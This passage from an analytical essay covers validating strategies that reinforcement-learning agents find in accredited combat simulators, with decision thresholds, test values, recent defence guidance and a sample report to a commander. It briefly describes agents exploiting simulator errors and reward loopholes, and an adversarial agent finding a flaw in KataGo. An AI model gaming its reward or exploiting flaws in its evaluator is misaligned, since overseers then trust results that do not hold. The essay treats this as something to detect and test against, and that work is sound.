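Suppose an authority has accredited the hill simulator for comparing officers' plans, and an analyst then has an RL agent search for strategies in it over a million battles. The accreditation arguably still applies, because the program, the combat tables and the terrain have not changed. The analyst can also write the agent's strategy out as orders and run it with 30 seeds, the same procedure the authority approved for officers' plans. If the replay shows only ordinary movements at ordinary ranges, the earlier checks cover everything that happened.

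The first argument against relying on an existing accreditation is the wording of the rules. The instruction defines an intended use to include how the user will apply the model, for example with people in the loop or by running many random battles. On a natural reading, searching the model with an optimiser is a new use. The manual also forbids accreditation until analysts have checked the model in the range of conditions where the user will rely on it. An optimiser's search determines that range only after the authority has signed the accreditation.

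The unchecked region can be large. Suppose a battle depends on ten quantities, such as range, speed and visibility, and analysts have checked the middle 80 per cent of each one's possible values. Only about 11 per cent of combinations (0.8¹⁰) have every quantity within its checked limits. Officers' plans tend to fall within those limits because the analysts chose the limits with such plans in mind, but nothing confines an agent's strategies to the same limits.

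Even inside the checked region, choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans that the simulator overrates. In the earlier example of 200 equally good plans, the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, but a long search chose a plan that it overrated by 16. An authority that accepted errors of up to 12 points would have approved this simulator, which was within that limit for about 95 per cent of plans. The chosen plan was outside the limit, and rewriting it as orders would not remove the error.

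The better view is that the evidence behind an accreditation carries over to a new use, but the approval does not. Analysts don't have to measure the gun's accuracy at 1,000 metres again just because an agent is now giving the orders, but they do have to check whether the win depends on anything outside the range of the old measurements. A practical arrangement is to accredit the simulator for finding candidate strategies, then separately validate the few events on which each promising win depends. For equipment tests, the department's manual similarly requires analysts to review earlier validation work for each new use.

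Rood's proposal to put the AI itself through VV&A works well for an agent that plays the enemy in a training game. Programmers can verify that the agent receives only the information its design allows, and intelligence officers can judge whether it fights enough like the enemy for the lesson being taught. That judgement is a recognisable kind of validation, though it may be difficult. An older RAND study of VV&A listed models of command decisions among the complications that had received too little attention.

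An agent that searches for weaknesses doesn't have to resemble a real commander. An agent trained to beat the Go program KataGo played like a beginner and still found a real flaw in it. An army could accredit such an agent as a search tool but would still need to validate each strategy the agent found. Retraining also produces a new policy, so an approval would have to name the version it covered.

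### What an unvalidated model can still do

In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) calls the central models of combat analysis "almost entirely unvalidated" and says that most can never be adequately validated, but identifies six legitimate uses for them. In later work, also at RAND, Hodges and James Dewar argue that a model needs validation if someone relies on its predictions. Without validation, it can still suggest hypotheses, illustrate an idea or support an argument whose assumptions are deliberately biased against its conclusion.

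RL is best suited to suggesting hypotheses. The value of a hypothesis depends on how it fares in later tests, so it can come from any source, even a bad model or a novel. The tests cost money, though. If 30 per cent of an agent's strategies exploit real weaknesses, the staff has to test about three to find one that does. At 5 per cent it has to test about 20, and asking experienced officers for ideas might be cheaper. Even a model used only for hypotheses therefore has to outperform other sources of ideas.

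In an *a fortiori* argument, an analyst sets every uncertain input to a value that is unfavourable to the strategy. If the strategy still wins, it should do better in reality. On dry ground, the late decoy passes this test for the gun's accuracy, because it still beats the simpler plan when the gun hits 12 per cent of the time instead of 5. It fails when mud also delays the second platoon by three turns.

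Such an argument covers only the doubts that the analyst knows about. Assuming accuracy figures that are unfavorable to the strategy doesn't account for the radios and mortars that the simulator leaves out.

Illustration is the riskiest of the three uses. A video of tanks slipping past Red's sensors explains the northern route better than a page of text, but a general who watches it may mistake it for evidence. Such a video is a fair way to present a weakness that other evidence supports.

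### Five decisions in order of stakes

No official document ranks the uses of an agent's discovery. The ordering below is a synthesis of the Defense Department's rule about matching effort to risk and the five premises: the advantage is real in the simulator (1), does not rest on a simulator error (2), holds under other assumptions (3) and against an adaptive opponent (4), and fits the commander's aims and what real forces can do (5).

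| Decision | What has to hold | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the simulator | The suspicious behaviour is repeatable | A replay with the same seed, and the specification or data it contradicts |
| Pose a question for a wargame | Premise 1 | Fresh seeds, a comparison with the ordinary plan, and a quick look for obvious flaws |
| Fund a trial | Premise 1, with no known failure of 2, 3 or 5 | A trace of the win to a few events, and a sweep showing which uncertain input matters most |
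| Adjust a plan | All five, for this operation and for as long as the enemy has to react | Records or small trials for the decisive events, an opponent trained to find a counter, and advice from the troops involved |
| Change forces or buy equipment | All five, across many scenarios and every plan the force could adopt | Independent simulators, free-play games with informed defenders, live trials, and a comparison with other ways to spend the money |

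Repairing a simulator or a game takes little evidence because the finding is about the software or the rules, which analysts can inspect directly. *The Next Step in Wargaming* (van der Kruijk, 2024), a Delft University of Technology thesis written during an internship at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a trial use of AI in the wargame *Take That Hill*. The trial showed that a player could win by always moving forward. The game's designers can confirm that in an afternoon and change the rules without finding out whether real infantry could do the same.

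A wargame about the finding also needs little evidence, because the human players will test whether an opponent can adapt. A trial needs more because it is expensive, and a team that has not worked out why the plan won may test the wrong part of it.

How much evidence is needed to adjust a plan depends on what happens if the finding is wrong. A defender who guards against a possible attack wastes only the resources spent on the precaution, whereas an attacker who adopts the agent's strategy may lose the battle. Suppose the strategy would gain 20 points over the ordinary plan if the finding is right and lose 60 if it is an artefact of the simulation. The attacker should adopt it only if the probability that the finding is right exceeds 60/(20 + 60), or 75 per cent.

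Procurement needs the most evidence because the money is hard to recover and the claim is about the whole force rather than one plan. To justify buying a second gun for the hill, the staff has to show that Red would lose no matter how it used the first one.

### The threshold for a hedge

The table ranks decisions by typical stakes, but the costs in a particular case can be worked out more exactly. A hedge is a measure that protects against a weakness that may or may not be real. Let p be the chance that the weakness is real and the enemy will exploit it, L the loss the hedge would then prevent, and C the cost of the hedge. Doing nothing costs pL on average and hedging costs C, so hedging is worthwhile when

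p > C/L.

If the possible loss is 100, a hedge that costs 5 is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 5 per cent, while one that costs 60 needs a probability above 60 per cent. In the earlier example, an argument with five moderately doubtful premises had a 33 per cent chance of holding. Such a finding is probably wrong, but it still justifies any hedge that costs less than 33, provided the enemy would be certain to exploit the weakness if it is real.

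Any assessment of the hedge has to include the problems it creates, such as the southern route Red leaves open when it moves its guard north.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a test. Suppose p is 40 per cent, L is 100 and C is 60. Without a test, the staff should do nothing and accept an average loss of 40. A perfect test would let the staff hedge only when the weakness is real, at an average cost of 24 (0.4 × 60). No test is therefore worth more than 16, so a trial that costs 20 is not worth running for this decision alone.

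Actual tests make mistakes. If a test detects 80 per cent of real weaknesses and raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the others, the staff will hedge in 44 per cent of cases, which adds 26.4 to the average cost. They will miss a real weakness in 8 per cent of cases, which adds another 8. The total is 34.4, so the test is worth only 5.6. A test that detects 60 per cent of real weaknesses and raises a false alarm for 40 per cent of the others is worth nothing, because a positive result would raise the probability only to 50 per cent, still below the threshold of 60, and the staff would do nothing whatever the result.

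These sums are easy to abuse, because someone who claims a big enough loss can justify almost any hedge. Using the agent's past results to estimate the odds makes this somewhat harder. If 3 of its last 40 findings survived testing, a new one should start with about a 7 or 8 per cent chance of surviving, however alarming its replay looks. The staff also has to count all the hedges together, because if an agent produces 50 findings a month, precautions that each looked cheap could use up the whole budget.

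### Rivals and urgency

The probability p includes the chance that an enemy will find the weakness, which depends partly on how hard it is to find. The KataGo adversaries needed only a fraction of the computation that went into KataGo, so a rival does not need an equally large programme to find one. Black and Darken describe Chinese military contests for wargaming AI and a system called Mozi, which is used partly to create and train agents. This shows that the Chinese military is building the tools to search for such weaknesses, but not that it has found any particular one.

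A rival may also find the same artefact. If both armies' simulators use a map that leaves out a river's steep banks, both sides' agents may send tanks across the river. An enemy that trusted this result would attack where its tanks could not cross, and a defender who had paid to guard that stretch would have wasted the money.

People can use the possibility that a rival is searching as an excuse to skip tests. The table shows when that possibility justifies skipping them. It assumes a 40 per cent chance that the weakness is real, in which case the enemy will eventually exploit it and cause a loss of 100. The test is free and always gives the correct result, but the enemy may attack before the test ends.

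| Cost of the hedge | Best choice without a test | Value of an instant test | Chance of an attack during the test that makes waiting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hedge | 3 | Above 8% |
| 30 | Hedge | 18 | Above 64% |
| 60 | Do nothing | 16 | None |

Urgency is a good reason to adopt a hedge without waiting if the hedge takes few resources, but a poor reason if it takes many. In the last row, a staff that hedged without a test would give up 60 to avoid an average loss of 40, however quickly the enemy was moving.

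A staff can often take a small precaution while it tests whether a larger one is needed. For example, it can post a lookout on the northern route while a trial measures how well sensors detect tanks there. Some tests, such as rerunning the battle with new random seeds, are so quick that there is no good reason to skip them.

A live trial can reveal a plan that must stay secret. Analysts can reduce this risk by testing one part of the plan in a place unconnected with the real operation.

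### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent official documents deal mainly with the quality of models and agents, and only indirectly with the strategies that agents discover. The two US Defense Department documents from 2024 set the general rules, and the instruction does not mention AI. The US Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation*, a major revision dated 16 May 2025, updates the Army's VV&A policy. It also establishes repositories, registries and catalogues for models, which could help an analyst find a second simulator and the records of earlier checks.

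Other Western work has concentrated on language models. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that games played by AI alone produced a coherent story but had "critical procedural failures". The models followed the rules and judged moves more clearly once the organisers had put the rules into a structured format. The centre wants to use such results to set conditions for using AI in its own training and planning. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes a testbed for cooperation between people and AI in intelligence work, where people play open-ended war games with or against characters run by language models. Neither project searched for weaknesses in a force.

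Black and Darken report that an earlier study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, funded by the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, collected possible uses of AI from wargame designers and other experts. These uses ranged from existing tools such as speech transcription to high-risk ideas such as generating courses of action. That range supports asking for different evidence for different uses, but the study is an assessment and sets no rules.

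The most detailed requirements for learning agents come from China. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) issued two standards on 27 November 2025, with contributors that included the National University of Defense Technology. They cover defence education, emergency response and business games. CICC's *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025) is a reference for developers and research organisations, and its main tests are:

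- more than 100 standard test cases at each level of opposition, including cases with lost messages and failed supply lines
- ten independent training runs, to see how consistently the agent learns
- games with professional human players, in which military experts score key decisions separately for compliance and innovation
- comparisons with rule-based programs, other RL methods and human experts.

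Scoring compliance and innovation separately is a good idea because it lets an expert mark a plan as unorthodox without marking it as bad. Under the standard, designers should also penalise improper behaviour so that agents do not exploit loopholes in the reward, but the German team's experience with ReLeGSim suggests that penalties alone may not be enough.

CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025) covers the wargame software, which must store enough data to reproduce a game exactly. Its training interface also accepts an optional random seed. These features would make it much easier to trace a surprising win. Together, the two standards provide good tests of whether an agent performs reliably inside a wargame. Neither includes a test that compares the wargame with firing trials, exercises or past battles, so an agent that wins by exploiting an error in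 the simulated terrain could still meet every requirement.

### What a decision-maker should receive

The Defense Department's list of minimum VV&A records covers the model, but someone deciding what to do about a finding also needs to know how the search produced it and which opponents it was tested against. The table shows a possible one-page report on the late decoy, addressed to the Red commander defending the hill. The objection, the accreditation and the proposed drill are invented for the example.

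| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and conditions | A crew that keeps firing at its first target can lose the hill to a second platoon in the wood. On dry ground, this holds if the gun hits less than about 20% of the time at 2,200 metres |
| Decision requested | Order the crew to switch to any nearer platoon that appears. Cost: an hour's drill |
| Model and approved use | Hill simulator, version with the repaired combat table. Accredited for comparing officers' plans, not for automated search |
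| Search and selection | One agent, retrained once after the repair. Number of plans compared and who chose this one |
| Result on fresh seeds | 7.7 points, against 4.6 for sending both platoons through the wood, with the margin of error |
| Decisive numbers | A 5% chance of a hit per turn at 2,200 metres, from army firing records |
| Known omissions | The simulator has no radios or mortars |
| Opponents | A scripted crew only. No games yet against people or a learning opponent |
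| Execution | Delays of up to two turns in Blue's orders cut the score to 6.9. If the gun also hits 12% of the time, it falls to 4.5 |
| Objection, and a test for it | A gunner doubts that a crew would fire at that range at all. Watch one in an exercise |
| Probability | The estimate, who made it, and how that person's earlier estimates turned out |

The entries on selection and opponents are the most tempting to leave out, because a strategy looks more impressive without them. The analyst should also attach the seeds, the replay and the orders, so that another team can repeat the result. Ideally, someone who did not build the agent should estimate the probability.

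This report is sufficient for the proposed drill. The order takes an hour and is easy to reverse, so the commander can give it before anyone has watched a crew in an exercise. If the same report were used to request a second gun, its entry on opponents would be reason enough to send it back, because nobody has yet checked whether a crew with better orders could hold the hill with only one gun.
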